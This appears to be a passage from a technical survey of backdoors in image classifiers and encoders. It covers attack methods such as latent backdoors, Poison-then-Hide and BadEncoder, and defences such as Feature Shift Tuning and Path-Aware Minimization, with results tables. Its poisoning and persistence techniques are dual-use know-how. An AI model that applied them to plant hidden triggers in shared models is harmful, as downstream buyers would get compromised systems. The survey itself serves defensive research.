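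Even when the groups are separate, linear probing still has to change the supplier's weights for the trigger, using clean pictures that barely activate them. Large learning rates probably helped. Min and colleagues used 0.3 to 0.7 for linear probing, compared with 0.01 to 0.03 for full fine-tuning. A buyer who tuned the last layer with a smaller learning rate might not have the same success, even at a 10% poisoning rate.

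The table does not include the form of partial retraining that takes the least compute, training a new random head on a frozen extractor, because linear probing here started from the supplier's last layer. FT-init used a new head and could also change the extractor, yet the resulting model still classified more than half of the triggered pictures as the target class. A new head alone would be unlikely to do better at these poisoning rates.

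### Why a frozen random head moves the features

FE-tuning and FT-init both start with a random head, and the large difference between them comes from what happens next. For a linear head with weights w_c for class c, the gradient of the loss with respect to the features z is

∂L/∂z = Σ_c (p_c − y_c) w_c,

where p_c and y_c are, as before, the predicted and correct probabilities of class c. If the supplier's head gives a clean picture's correct class a probability of 0.99, the coefficient for that class is −0.01. A random head with small weights gives each of ten classes a probability near 0.1, so the coefficient is about −0.9. The coefficient is thus 90 times larger at the start, although a random head's smaller weights offset some of this.

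In FT-init, this pressure on the features soon fades, because the new head can learn where each class already lies, and the old features are good enough for 94% accuracy. Once the head has learned this, the coefficients are small again and the extractor changes little. Freezing the head prevents it from adapting to the old features, so the features have to change instead.

The toy model shows how this can break a backdoor whose trigger moves an A input from (1,0,0) to (0,1,0), where ordinary B inputs lie. Suppose the random head is d = (−0.3, 0.2, 0), which labels both classes wrongly. A trainable head can fix this by reversing both signs, but it then still labels the triggered input B. If the head is frozen, the extractor might instead swap the two classes, moving A to (0,1,0) and B to (1,0,0). The head then correctly labels the triggered input A if it stays at (0,1,0), but the backdoor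 survives if it moves to (1,0,0) with the ordinary B inputs.

Which of these happens depends on how much the extractor uses the same weights for triggered inputs and for ordinary inputs of the target class. Clean data do not determine the outcome. On CIFAR-10 with a 1% Blended trigger, Min and colleagues found that FE-tuning separated the two groups, while full fine-tuning and FT-init left them mixed.

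FE-tuning did much worse on German traffic signs, where attack success still averaged 43.9% over 16 attack settings and reached 96.1% for Blended at a 5% poisoning rate. Longer training on clean data with FE-tuning or FT-init also raised attack success, bringing back some of the backdoor.

### Feature Shift Tuning

Min and colleagues designed Feature Shift Tuning to move the features without giving up a trainable head. It starts from the supplier's extractor and a random last layer, and trains both to minimise

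L(θ, w) + α⟨w, w₀⟩, subject to ‖w‖ = ‖w₀‖.

Here θ stands for the extractor's weights, w for the new head's weights, and w₀ for the weights of the supplier's old last layer. L is the usual classification loss on the trusted data. The inner product ⟨w, w₀⟩ is the sum of the products of matching weights, and α sets how much it counts.

Because the two heads have equal length, their inner product is ‖w₀‖² times the cosine of the angle between them, so the penalty depends only on that angle. It is largest when the heads point in the same direction and smallest when they point in opposite directions. Without the length constraint, training could lower the penalty indefinitely by enlarging w in the direction of −w₀, and the classification loss would become negligible by comparison.

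The gradient of the penalty with respect to w is αw₀, so each step pushes the head away from the supplier's weights. The penalty affects the extractor indirectly. Ignoring biases, if w reached −w₀, the class that used to score highest for a picture would score lowest, and the extractor would have to change the features to restore the right answer.

Each training step updates the extractor and the head, then rescales the head to its required length. On CIFAR-10, Min and colleagues ran this training for 10 passes over the trusted data, compared with 100 for FE-tuning and FT-init. The table gives average attack success, followed by average clean accuracy.

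| Data set | No defence | FT-init | FE-tuning | Feature Shift Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.8% / 94.1% | 43.9% / 93.4% | 11.8% / 91.5% | 0.5% / 93.1% |
| German traffic signs | 82.1% / 97.4% | 67.0% / 97.3% | 43.9% / 95.2% | 0.4% / 96.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 95.4% / 85.2% | 1.9% / 80.4% | 0.01% / 71.5% | 0.2% / 79.7% |

The CIFAR-10 averages cover 19 combinations of attack and poisoning rate, with rates no higher than 5%. Feature Shift Tuning's worst result among them was 3.07%. It also worked at rates of 10% to 30%, so a buyer would not need to know the poisoning rate to use it.

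On Tiny-ImageNet, FT-init did nearly as well and kept slightly more accuracy. Min and colleagues suggest that a new head with full fine-tuning works better on large models and data sets. But the attacks also differed. For CIFAR-10 they trained the network on poisoned pictures from the start, whereas for Tiny-ImageNet they took a network already trained on clean pictures and added the backdoor in ten passes at a low learning rate. The shorter attack may have changed the lower layers less. If so, FT-init did well because of how the attacker worked, which a buyer cannot control.

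Feature Shift Tuning brought overall attack success on CIFAR-10 below 2% with only 50 trusted images, an average of five per class. Min and colleagues credit the constraint on the length of the head's weights, which limits how far a small sample can change them. The method also starts from the supplier's extractor, so there is less to relearn than when a buyer rebuilds several layers. Attack success fell below 5% once α reached 0.1, and the choice of α made little difference beyond that, with higher values lowering accuracy by less than 1.5 points.

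Some attacks deliberately keep triggered images close to the target class in feature space, which should be the hardest case for a new head. On CIFAR-10 with a 0.3% poisoning rate, Feature Shift Tuning cut the success rate of one such attack from 83.0% to 1.4%. Min and colleagues also trained six backdoored networks with a direct penalty on differences between triggered and clean features, as a dishonest supplier might. After Feature Shift Tuning, attack success was below 1% in all six.

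The result depended on which layers were treated as the head. VGG19, another image network, has several linear layers at the top, and penalizing only the last one did not remove the backdoor. With the penalty on every linear layer, average attack success was 6.2%, still well above the ResNet-18 figure.

### Two CIFAR-10 studies that disagree

Min et al. and Wang et al. each poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with a Blended trigger and retrained only the last layer. The backdoor nearly disappeared in Min et al.'s experiment but hardly changed in Wang et al.'s.

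| | Min and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-18 | WRN16-1 |
| Features entering the last layer, in the standard design | 512 | 64 |
| Original training | Classification, 100 passes | Classification and picture redrawing, 200 passes |
| Clean accuracy before retraining | 94.4% | 89.0% |
| Last layer at the start of retraining | Supplier's | Random |
| Trusted pictures | 1,000 | 2,500 |
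| Attack success after retraining | Below 5% | 97.4% |

Wang and colleagues discarded the old last layer and had more trusted data. These two differences should have helped, so they make the disagreement harder to understand.

One possible explanation is that the network is narrower, so its 64 features may leave triggered pictures less room for a region of their own. Width alone doesn't force the groups together, though, because a linear head uses at most nine independent directions to tell ten classes apart, which leaves 55 in the narrow network. The smaller network as a whole may still have learned a cruder solution.

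The original training differed as well. The redrawing task probably kept the triggered features in WRN16-1 from coinciding with those of the target class, but the triggered features could still lie on the target's side of any boundary a new linear head was likely to learn. The head's training is another possible cause, since Wang and colleagues used a much smaller learning rate (0.001) and a different update algorithm, and randomly switched off half the units. The triggers may also have differed in pattern or strength. Neither study tests any of these explanations.

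A third study makes width less likely to be the main cause. In *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, Wei, Liu and Zha (2024) used PreAct-ResNet18, a close relative of ResNet-18 with equally wide features, with a Blended trigger at a 10% poisoning rate and 2,500 trusted pictures. Full fine-tuning left attack success at 96.1%, whereas Min and colleagues had found it effective at that poisoning rate. The two studies used nearly the same network, so the difference probably lies in the trigger or the training settings. Changing one factor at a time on both networks would identify the cause.

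Until someone does that, 10% is not a threshold above which linear probing is safe. A buyer would not know the poisoning rate anyway.

### How far fine-tuning moves the weights

Wei and colleagues argue that plain fine-tuning moves the weights in a useful direction but not far enough. They drew a straight line in weight space from the backdoored network θ₀ through its fine-tuned version θ₁, and tested networks along it, θ₀ + t(θ₁ − θ₀). At t = 1, attack success was still high for three of the four attacks. Between t = 1 and t = 2 it dropped sharply, with little harm to performance on clean pictures. They had fine-tuned on all the available clean pictures, so a shortage of data was not the reason fine-tuning fell short.

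They support this with an approximation. If training on poisoned data left θ₀ at a minimum of the backdoor loss, the loss on triggered inputs with the attacker's label, then that loss grows near θ₀ by about

(t²/2)(θ₁ − θ₀)ᵀH(θ₁ − θ₀),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves. Doubling the distance would then quadruple the increase. In a direction where the loss is nearly flat, however, even a long move achieves little, and an attacker can exploit this by training the backdoor into a flat region.

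Their defence moves the weights of the linear layers as far from the supplier's as possible while keeping the clean loss within a set limit. Like Feature Shift Tuning, it holds the size of the weights fixed, because enlarging a head would increase the distance without changing its predictions. The defence cut the Blended backdoor's success rate from 99.9% to 0.22%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.5% to 92.3%. When the attacker trained for flatness, a BadNet backdoor still succeeded 26% to 71% of the time after full fine-tuning, depending on the strength of the flatness setting, but at most 1.24% of the time after this defence.

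The setting λ controls how heavily the method penalises a loss of clean performance. In one test against the Blended attack, raising λ from 10 to 40 improved clean accuracy from 92.3% to 92.8% but also raised attack success from 0.22% to 23.4%. A buyer who has no triggered pictures can't measure attack success, and would choose the worse network by picking the setting with the best clean accuracy.

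### Malware classifiers on which the variants failed

All of these results come from images. *PBP*, presented at a security conference in 2025, tested the same variants on fully connected networks that classify software as benign or malicious. The attacker wanted malware with the trigger to pass as benign. The trigger worked for malware in general in EMBER, a collection of Windows programs, but protected one malware family in AndroZoo, a collection of Android apps. The buyer had 10% of the training data, which for EMBER means 60,000 trusted samples.

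The table gives attack success after each treatment.

| Method | EMBER, all rates from 0.5% to 5% | AndroZoo, 0.5% | AndroZoo, 1% | AndroZoo, 2% | AndroZoo, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 99.4% to 99.8% | 98.7% | 99.9% | 98.9% | 100% |
| Full fine-tuning | 99.5% to 99.9% | 81.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| FT-init | 99.3% to 99.9% | 82.4% | 98.6% | 56.2% | 99.9% |
| FE-tuning | 99.2% to 99.8% | 70.4% | 97.1% | 0.03% | 56.1% |
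| Feature Shift Tuning | 99.6% to 99.8% | 81.1% | 98.8% | 0.01% | 1.9% |
| *PBP* | 15.4% to 17.8% | 3.8% | 13.3% | 4.7% | 0.9% |

On EMBER, discarding the head, freezing a random one or forcing it away from the old weights made no practical difference. On AndroZoo, Feature Shift Tuning worked only at the two higher poisoning rates. FE-tuning worked at 2% but not at 5%. This is hard to explain by the rate and may be due to the particular random head.

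The attacker built the EMBER trigger from feature values that occur in benign programs, so the network may learn from the buyer's clean data to associate parts of the trigger with the benign class. This could explain part of the failure but not all of it, because the neurons examined in a cleanly trained network responded much the same to malware with and without the trigger.

*PBP* reports that a network fine-tuned only on clean data often converges back to the backdoored function, even after its weights have been deliberately disturbed. Its defence is meant to prevent this. It first trains a fresh network on the trusted data so that the averages and variances of its layer outputs match those of the supplier's network, and records which weights receive the largest gradients. Then it adds noise to the supplier's weights and fine-tunes them, but reverses the updates to the recorded weights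 on alternate rounds.

On EMBER this lowered clean accuracy from about 99% to 96.5%, which more than tripled the error rate. Roughly one in six triggered malware samples was still classified as benign. A company that scans millions of files might well reject that tradeoff.

### Backdoors that return after cleaning

A low attack success rate can also be temporary. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, took networks that various defences had cleaned and trained them for five more passes on 1,000 pictures, a few of which carried the trigger and the attacker's label. They did the same with a network that had never had a backdoor. These are the results for Feature Shift Tuning on CIFAR-10, after an original poisoning rate of 5%:

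| Trigger | Triggered pictures among the 1,000 | Attack success after cleaning | After the extra training | Never-backdoored network after the same training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 5 | 0.78% | 100% | 0.20% |
| Blended | 1 | 0.81% | 99.87% | 8.12% |
| SSBA | 10 | 0.63% | 85.53% | 1.26% |
| LC | 2 | 0.41% | 90.36% | 1.33% |

The comparison with the never-backdoored network is essential because enough triggered pictures would plant a backdoor in any network. Min and colleagues therefore used only a few. A single Blended picture restored almost the whole backdoor in the cleaned network, so that network must have kept much of what it had learned about the trigger.

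Feature Shift Tuning had pushed the last layer away from the supplier's weights, so the remnant was probably in the extractor. The toy model suggests how the backdoor could revive so fast. After cleaning, the extractor still gives a triggered A input the features (1,0,1), but the third feature no longer raises the head's score for B. One triggered picture labelled B produces a gradient on the third weight, and no clean picture produces an opposing one. In a network without a backdoor, the extractor has no feature for the trigger, so the mislabelled picture has the same features as an ordinary A, and the correctly labelled A pictures outweigh it.

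A buyer who cleans a network and later updates it with new pictures from the web could unknowingly restore the backdoor if one in a thousand of those pictures is poisoned. A frozen extractor with a new head keeps all of the supplier's trigger features, so it may be at least as vulnerable, but these experiments did not test that case.

Min and colleagues also reactivated backdoors without changing the cleaned network, by adding a faint pattern, computed for each picture, to inputs that already carried the trigger. This raised attack success by 66 points on average across five defences, but had little effect on networks that had never had a backdoor. This suggests that part of what the defences removed was the response to the exact trigger. Abad and colleagues later found alternative triggers in cleaned networks, which fits this interpretation.

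For comparison, Min and colleagues cleaned networks with the real trigger by training them on triggered pictures with the correct labels. After the same extra training, attack success in these networks was at most 4.93%. The difference also appeared when they mixed the weights of each cleaned network with those of the backdoored original. Networks cleaned with the real trigger kept a low attack success rate until the original supplied over 80% of the mixture. The other defences had left the weights too close to the original's, and attack success passed 20% once the original's share exceeded about half.

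A buyer does not have the real trigger, so Min and colleagues used an estimate reconstructed from the network. Training on the estimate alone gave low attack success at first, but the extra training brought it back to between 69% and 100%. Their method, Path-Aware Minimization, calculates each update at a point some way back towards the supplier's weights,

W + ρ(W₀ − W)/‖W₀ − W‖,

and applies it to the current weights W. W₀ is the supplier's network and ρ the length of the step back. The backdoor is stronger at that point, so it produces a larger correction, and W moves further from W₀ than it otherwise would.

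With a 5% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, this method left average attack success at 2.2% after cleaning and 4.6% after the extra training, and lowered clean accuracy by about two points. It updates every layer, so it loses the efficiency of retraining only the top of a network.

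## Latent backdoors planted below the replaced layers

Most of the attackers described so far trained a backdoor into a whole network without planning for a buyer who would replace the head. In *Regula Sub-rosa*, Yao, Li and colleagues studied an attacker who expects this replacement, and so puts the backdoor in the layers the buyer is likely to keep and aims it at a class the buyer will add later. They call the backdoor latent because the supplied network has no label for the target class and so cannot yet produce the attacker's chosen output.

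### How the buyer completes the backdoor

Suppose a supplier offers a network that recognises celebrities, and a company plans to adapt it to recognise its employees. The attacker wants the adapted network to identify anyone wearing the trigger as one particular employee. The attacker needs a few photographs of that employee and some ordinary photographs of other people to do this.

The attacker picks an internal layer, K_t, and trains the network so that every triggered picture produces nearly the same features at that layer as the employee's photographs. The training combines the usual classification loss with a penalty on the distance between the features of triggered pictures and the employee's average features. Afterwards the attacker restores the original head, so the network again recognises only celebrities.

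The company completes the backdoor when it adds a new head with a label for each employee and trains it on clean, correctly labelled photographs. The head learns to give the targeted employee's label to that person's features, and pictures with the trigger have almost the same features. Checking each label of the supplied network for a trigger cannot find the backdoor, because the network has no label for that employee yet. Yao and colleagues ran one such search, Neural Cleanse, on a buyer's finished network, but the trigger it reconstructed was quite unlike the real one.

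Yao and colleagues state as a lemma that if the buyer freezes at least the first K_t layers and the buyer's task includes the target class, the latent backdoor becomes active with high probability. The proof is the shared-features argument that the frozen layers keep giving triggered and target-class inputs similar features, whatever the buyer does to the layers above. Yao and colleagues conclude that the attack succeeds about as often as the buyer's network classifies clean inputs correctly.

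The proof is informal because it leaves out the margin that a near-match requires. In practice, the attack's success rate can exceed the network's accuracy on clean inputs. The penalty pulls triggered pictures towards the average of the target class, where a head is likely to be most confident, while real pictures of that class are scattered around that average.

Choosing a different type of head does very little to stop a latent backdoor. In *TrojanZoo*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) put several kinds of classifier on top of a feature extractor with a latent backdoor. Attack success was between 99.8% and 99.9%, whether the classifier was two fully connected layers or a non-neural model (a Bayes classifier, a support vector machine or a random forest).

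The lemma does not apply if the buyer never adds the target class. The trigger could then still cause errors, but the attacker would not control which label the model outputs.

### Results on four tasks

Yao and colleagues tested the attack on four tasks. In the digit task, the supplier trained the network on 0 to 4 and the buyer retrained it on 5 to 9. For traffic signs, the supplier used German signs and the buyer used 17 classes of American ones. For faces, the supplier used celebrities and the buyer used 65 other people. In the iris task, the buyer adapted the same face network to tell 520 people apart by their irises. The trigger was a square in the corner that covered 4% of the picture.

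| Task | Layers the buyer froze | Target pictures the attacker had | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy with a clean supplier network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 3 of 4 | 45 | 96.6% | 97.3% | 96.0% |
| Traffic signs | 6 of 8 | 50 | 100% | 85.6% | 84.7% |
| Faces | 14 of 16 | 45 | 100% | 91.8% | 97.4% |
| Irises | 15 of 16 | 3 | 100% | 90.8% | 90.4% |

On three tasks the buyer's network was slightly more accurate than one built on a clean supplier network. The face network was 5.6 points less accurate, possibly because the attacker, to save computation, had retrained it on only 31 of its roughly 2,600 people. That may have damaged features useful for telling other faces apart.

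The iris result shows that the supplier's task can differ a lot from the buyer's. But the attacker has to know the buyer's task in advance, because they first retrain the face network on other people's irises.

With a single picture of the target, average attack success was 46.6% for digits, 70.1% for traffic signs, 92.4% for faces and 78.6% for irises. Success fell most on the small digit network. Yao and colleagues think this is because larger networks can adjust their features more freely to match the target's.

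In all these tests, the attacker's pictures of the target came from the same collection as the buyer's training data, which makes the match easier. Yao and colleagues therefore repeated the traffic-sign attack with their own phone photographs of stop signs on American streets. The buyer's network, trained on a standard set of American signs, classified every triggered sign as a stop sign and classified 88.8% of ordinary signs correctly. When the attacker used only one photograph, the attack succeeded 67.1% of the time on average.

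An attacker who cannot predict which class the buyer will add can plant several latent backdoors at once. In a test with politicians' faces, attack success stayed near 100% for up to three targets and was still 60% for nine.

### How many layers the buyer has to retrain

Yao and colleagues ran the layer experiment on the face network, which has 13 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. They matched the features at layer 14, the first fully connected layer, and then varied how many layers the buyer froze, from none to 15.

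The attack succeeded 100% of the time when the buyer retrained only the layers above layer 14, whether the buyer froze 14 layers or 15. Success fell to 0% when the buyer also trained any layer below layer 14. Training those lower layers further from the supplier's weights was enough to destroy the match, so the buyer did not have to re-initialise them.

Clean accuracy fell as the buyer trained more layers. The buyer had about 6,000 pictures, too few to train all 16 layers without overfitting (fitting accidental details of the training pictures). A buyer who used clean accuracy to decide how many layers to train would therefore tend to keep more of the supplier's layers, including those that contain the backdoor.

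An attacker wants to match the features at the lowest layer possible, since a close match at one frozen layer generally persists through the frozen layers above it. In experiments by Yao and colleagues, the lowest layer at which the attack worked well was the first fully connected layer for digits, faces and irises, and the last convolutional layer for traffic signs. The early convolutional layers produce a very large number of features, about 25,000 in the face network, and the attacker's training often failed to converge on a match. Yao and colleagues attribute this to limited data and computing power, and expect that an attacker with much more of both might reach lower layers.

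The buyer needs to cut below K_t but cannot determine K_t from the weights. Yao and colleagues suggest that the buyer plant a latent backdoor in the downloaded network, find the lowest layer at which this works, and retrain from below that layer. This would give the buyer a reasonable estimate of what a similar attacker could do, but it would not protect against one with a better method or a larger budget. It would also require more expertise than most people who download a network have. Cutting much lower as a precaution would reduce accuracy.

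The supplier can also influence which layers the buyer replaces. Instructions for reusing a network commonly recommend which layers to freeze, and an attacker can recommend freezing every layer up to K_t, or a few more as a margin. This advice would look normal. In the digit task, for example, freezing three of the four layers is sensible because the old and new tasks are so similar.

A buyer can ignore the attacker's advice about where to start retraining and choose a lower layer. In the face network, retraining from layer 13 upwards would have removed the backdoor, with some loss of accuracy. But if the attacker recommends starting at a higher layer than the backdoor needs to survive, retraining one extra layer may not remove it.

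In *Backdoor Attacks against Transfer Learning with Pre-trained Deep Learning Models*, Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2020) also assume that the attacker knows which layers the buyer froze, and note that a few queries to the finished model can reveal this. The match that a latent backdoor relies on can fail when the buyer trains the layers that produce it. Their attack addresses this by selecting neurons whose weights change little during fine-tuning.

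### Latent backdoors at three depths

In the supplement to *Trap and Replace*, Wang, Hong and colleagues tested their defence against latent backdoors. They again replaced the top three of the 14 layers in their CIFAR-10 network. The attacker matched the features of triggered inputs to those of the target class at the input of layer 14, 12 or 10. The table gives attack success after the replacement, then clean accuracy.

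| Where the features match | New layers only | New layers, after training with the drawing head |
|---|---|---|
| Input of layer 14, inside the replaced part | 93.6% / 82.1% | 4.3% / 84.5% |
| Input of layer 12, exactly at the cut | 90.6% / 84.1% | 4.6% / 84.7% |
| Input of layer 10, inside the frozen part | 84.7% / 83.5% | 0.7% / 85.4% |

The lemma predicts the new layers' failures when the match lies at or below the cut, but not the failure in the first row. In that case, the buyer discarded two of the layers that produced the match. The face experiment suggests this should stop the attack, yet 93.6% of triggered pictures were still classified as the target class.

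A likely explanation is that the attacker measures the match only at layer K_t. The training adjusts every layer up to K_t, so triggered pictures may already resemble the target class in lower layers. How far down this goes probably depends on the network, the trigger and the training. Retraining from just below K_t evidently removed the resemblance in the face network, but a buyer who learned K_t would still not know that a cut just below it was safe.

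Attack success was lowest for the deepest match, at layer 10, perhaps because features are hard to match at low layers, as Yao and colleagues found. The supplement gives no success rates from before the replacement, so this backdoor may have been weaker from the start.

Training with the drawing head, which keeps the features of different pictures apart, made the replacement work at all three depths. The remaining 4% or so in the first two rows is somewhat above the 2% expected from ordinary errors. A buyer of a finished network cannot use this defence, and a dishonest supplier would leave out the drawing head.

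### When full fine-tuning is enough

Yao and colleagues reported a 0% attack success rate after full fine-tuning, which made it look like a reliable defense. The survey *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020) listed survival through fine-tuning as an open problem for attackers, on the grounds that training a few layers could disable a backdoor.

Pang and colleagues found an exception when the supplier's and buyer's tasks used the same CIFAR-10 data. Full fine-tuning reduced a latent backdoor's success rate only from 100% to 95.3%, but cut an ordinary BadNets backdoor's from 72.4% to 30.4%. The latent backdoor may have survived because the network already performed the task well, which keeps gradients small. Yao and colleagues' buyer had to train the network to recognize 65 new faces, which presumably changed the lower layers more.

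When Pang and colleagues moved the latent backdoor from a ten-class version of the photograph collection ImageNet to CIFAR-10, its success rate fell to 10%, which is chance for ten classes, while BadNets still reached 77%. They suggest that attacks optimised for one dataset fit it too closely to transfer. Alternatively, the new task may have had no class with the features that the attacker had matched, in which case the lemma would not apply even with every lower layer frozen.

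Sha, He and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, argued that fine-tuning the whole network defeats most image backdoors if the learning rate is high enough. In their transfer test on CIFAR-10, the buyer replaced the classification layer and then trained the whole network. After 100 passes over the data, the success rate of a BadNets backdoor fell from 94.5% to 22.1%. They then tried a schedule that repeatedly raises the learning rate to a high value to erase the backdoor and lowers it again to preserve accuracy. This cut the success rate to 9.6% within three passes, with clean accuracy at 93.6%.

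These are good results for a method that takes little compute, and they help explain why buyers who use small learning rates do so much worse. But the attackers in that transfer test had not designed their backdoors to survive fine-tuning.

*Pre-trained Trojan Attacks for Visual Recognition* (2023) describes a backdoor meant to persist when buyers fine-tune one vision network for different tasks, including object detection. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) describes a backdoor for models that control robots, placed only in the parts whose weights fine-tuning barely changes. It reports an average attack success rate of 95.3% on one set of simulated tasks after fine-tuning on clean data.

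A supplier can also put a backdoor in the network's architecture, the way its components are connected, rather than in its weights. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), such a backdoor survived many passes of fine-tuning from German to Belgian traffic signs, whereas a BadNets backdoor faded slowly and one written directly into the weights disappeared after a single pass. Retraining changes only the weights, so a buyer would have to inspect or replace the architecture.

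### A 2026 attack that survives full fine-tuning

*Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against relying on full fine-tuning. The attacker collects a small set of pictures similar to those the buyer will use, and trains the network on the buyer's likely task and the backdoor together. The attacker then chooses a trigger that works across several simulated versions of the buyer's fine-tuning. Before release, the attacker trains the network to stop responding to the trigger, but the buyer's fine-tuning restores the response.

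In the main test, the supplier's network was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The buyer fine-tuned all of it to recognise 45 kinds of scene in aerial pictures, and the target class was "parking lot". Attack success was 0.01% in the supplied network and 87.1% after fine-tuning, with clean accuracy at 92.9%. A latent backdoor in the same test reached 2.3% attack success, which is about chance for 45 classes, and the best of the other earlier attacks reached 22.4%.

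The attack does not need the buyer's own data. When the attacker and the buyer used different collections of aerial pictures, the trigger still changed ResNet-50's label to "parking lot" for 87.5% of eligible pictures. This stricter measure counts only pictures from other classes that the network did not already label "parking lot". The rate was 48.9% in CLIP and 39.7% in DINOv2, two widely used image encoders. For latent backdoors, it was below 1% in all three networks.

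The stricter measure matters a great deal when there are few classes. On microscope images labelled as with or without a tumour, the latent backdoor in ResNet-50 had an apparent success rate of 57.0%, but the trigger changed the classification of only 1.9% of the eligible images. The corresponding figures for *Poison-then-Hide* were 91.9% and 71.8%. Two of the older attacks also changed the classification of more than half of the eligible images, so the new attack's advantage was much smaller on these images than on aerial pictures.

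More trusted data did not remove the backdoor. In a test on house numbers, the attacker had 3,000 pictures and the buyer had about 200 times as many. The buyer's network reached 97.6% clean accuracy, but the attack still succeeded 55.3% of the time.

Jin and colleagues think the backdoor survives because it uses the same features as the ordinary task, so the buyer's training would tend to preserve them. In their tests, backdoored networks that had learned the ordinary task better before release tended to have higher attack success after fine-tuning, with a correlation of 0.54. This is suggestive but doesn't fully explain survival, because networks backdoored with an older attack also learned the ordinary task fairly well, yet their backdoors mostly failed to survive. Fine-tuning also erased most of the backdoor when the optimised trigger was replaced with noise or a wave pattern. Jin and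 colleagues say their mathematics does not establish how the buyer's training reactivates the trigger.

The attacker still has to guess the buyer's task and roughly what its pictures look like. When the attacker prepared for photographs of house numbers and the buyer trained on handwritten digits, the trigger changed the classification of only 0.04% of eligible pictures, even though the ten classes were the same. The attack also failed completely when the buyer's data included clean, correctly labelled copies of all the pictures the attacker had poisoned. When the data included copies of only a quarter or half of them, the results varied enormously between runs. An attacker may well take pictures from a public collection, so adding such collections to the trusted data could help, but the buyer would not know which ones to add.

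Jin and colleagues did not test new upper layers on a frozen extractor. Their closest experiment used LoRA, which trains small added sets of weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. In a single run on house numbers, the buyer trained 2.5% of the parameters and the attack succeeded 55.0% of the time, about as often as after full fine-tuning. Training less of the network therefore seems unlikely to help, though discarding several upper layers might have a different effect.

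Several defences reduced attack success only temporarily. Pruning the fine-tuned aerial-picture network cut attack success to 20.1%, but it also cut clean accuracy to 61.7%. Further training on clean data to recover the accuracy raised attack success to 47.6%.

One specialised method, CLIP-Inspector, did work. It searches for a trigger using images unrelated to the task, then trains the network to resist what it finds. It flagged all five backdoored CLIP networks and reduced attack success to 2.2%, with clean accuracy at 95.1%. It applies only to CLIP, so a buyer of the ResNet-50 could not have used it.

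## New classifiers on backdoored image encoders

An image encoder comes without a classification head, so every buyer has to train one, and any backdoor must be in the encoder's features. An attack on an encoder counts as a success only if it still works after the buyer has trained a head on clean data, which makes encoders the hardest case for removing backdoors by replacing and retraining the upper layers.

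### Pre-training without labels

Developers usually train these encoders by self-supervised learning, which uses pictures that nobody has labelled. One common method, SimCLR, makes two altered copies of each picture by random cropping, blurring and similar changes. It then trains the encoder to give the two copies similar features, and to give copies of different pictures dissimilar ones. For copies i and j of the same picture, in a batch of N pictures, the loss is

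ℓ(i, j) = −log [ exp(s(z_i, z_j)/τ) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(s(z_i, z_k)/τ) ].

Here z_i is a vector that a small extra network computes from the features of copy i, s is cosine similarity, and the sum covers the other 2N − 1 copies in the batch. The constant τ sets how much the most similar copies dominate the sum. The loss is small when copy i is much more similar to copy j than to any other copy.

CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pictures with captions, applies the same idea to pairs of pictures and texts. It has a text encoder as well as an image encoder, and training makes each picture's features similar to those of its own caption. A user can then build a classifier without training anything, by writing a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a truck". The classifier picks the class whose sentence features are most similar to the picture's features. In this zero-shot classifier,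 the sentence features serve as the head.

Neither kind of pre-training uses the buyer's classes, so an attacker has no label to attach a trigger to, but can attach it to the features of a chosen picture.

### A backdoor tied to one photograph

*BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) describes an attacker who starts with a clean encoder and one ordinary picture of the target class, such as a photograph of a truck. The attacker trains the encoder further so that any picture with the trigger gets nearly the same features as the truck photograph, while clean pictures keep the features they had before. Keeping the clean features preserves the buyer's accuracy, and the backdoor also depends on it, because the buyer's new head has to classify the truck photograph as a truck.

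An experiment on STL10, a set of photographs in ten classes, shows this dependence. The full attack succeeded 99.7% of the time. When Jia and colleagues dropped the requirement to preserve the features of clean pictures in general, clean accuracy fell from 76% to 50% and attack success fell to 9.1%, about chance. Because the encoder was damaged, the new head misclassified the truck photograph and no longer classified the triggered pictures as trucks.

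The main tests used a ResNet18 encoder trained on CIFAR-10 with self-supervised learning. The buyer froze it and trained a classifier with two hidden layers on clean images from another data set. The trigger was a white square in the corner. Jia and colleagues also attacked two publicly released encoders, CLIP and one that Google had trained on ImageNet.

| Encoder | Buyer's task | Attack success, clean encoder | Attack success, backdoored encoder | Clean accuracy, clean encoder | Clean accuracy, backdoored encoder |
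|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 (CIFAR-10) | STL10 | 10.4% | 99.7% | 76.1% | 76.2% |
| ResNet18 (CIFAR-10) | Traffic signs | 2.8% | 98.6% | 81.8% | 82.3% |
| ResNet18 (CIFAR-10) | House numbers | 37.5% | 99.1% | 58.5% | 69.3% |
| Google's encoder | STL10 | 10.2% | 99.99% | 95.7% | 95.7% |
| Google's encoder | Traffic signs | 5.5% | 98.9% | 76.5% | 78.4% |
| CLIP | STL10 | 10.0% | 99.8% | 97.1% | 96.7% |
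| CLIP | Traffic signs | 5.4% | 99.3% | 82.4% | 82.1% |
| CLIP, zero-shot | STL10 | 10.1% | 99.96% | 94.6% | 92.8% |

These success rates include pictures that belong to the target class, so even a clean encoder scores about 10% on STL10. The rate for house numbers is higher partly because the target, the digit 1, is the most common class.

Training a new head on a frozen encoder removed essentially none of the backdoor, as expected from the shared-features argument. Accuracy on clean images did not reveal the backdoor either. On house numbers, the backdoored encoder was almost 11 points more accurate than the clean one, perhaps because the attacker's extra training improved its features for these noisy images.

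The attack can fail if the attacker picks the wrong photograph. With three different truck photographs, the attack success rates were 99.7%, 11.6% and 0.2%. In the two failures, the buyer's classifier misclassified the photograph itself. The attacker cannot check for this in advance because the buyer trains the classifier later. Using all three photographs together gave a success rate of 99.2%.

The backdoor can still affect the new head's output despite such a failure. The triggered pictures share the photograph's features, so the head presumably gives them all the same wrong label, like the inputs that the toy trigger sends to (0,0,10).

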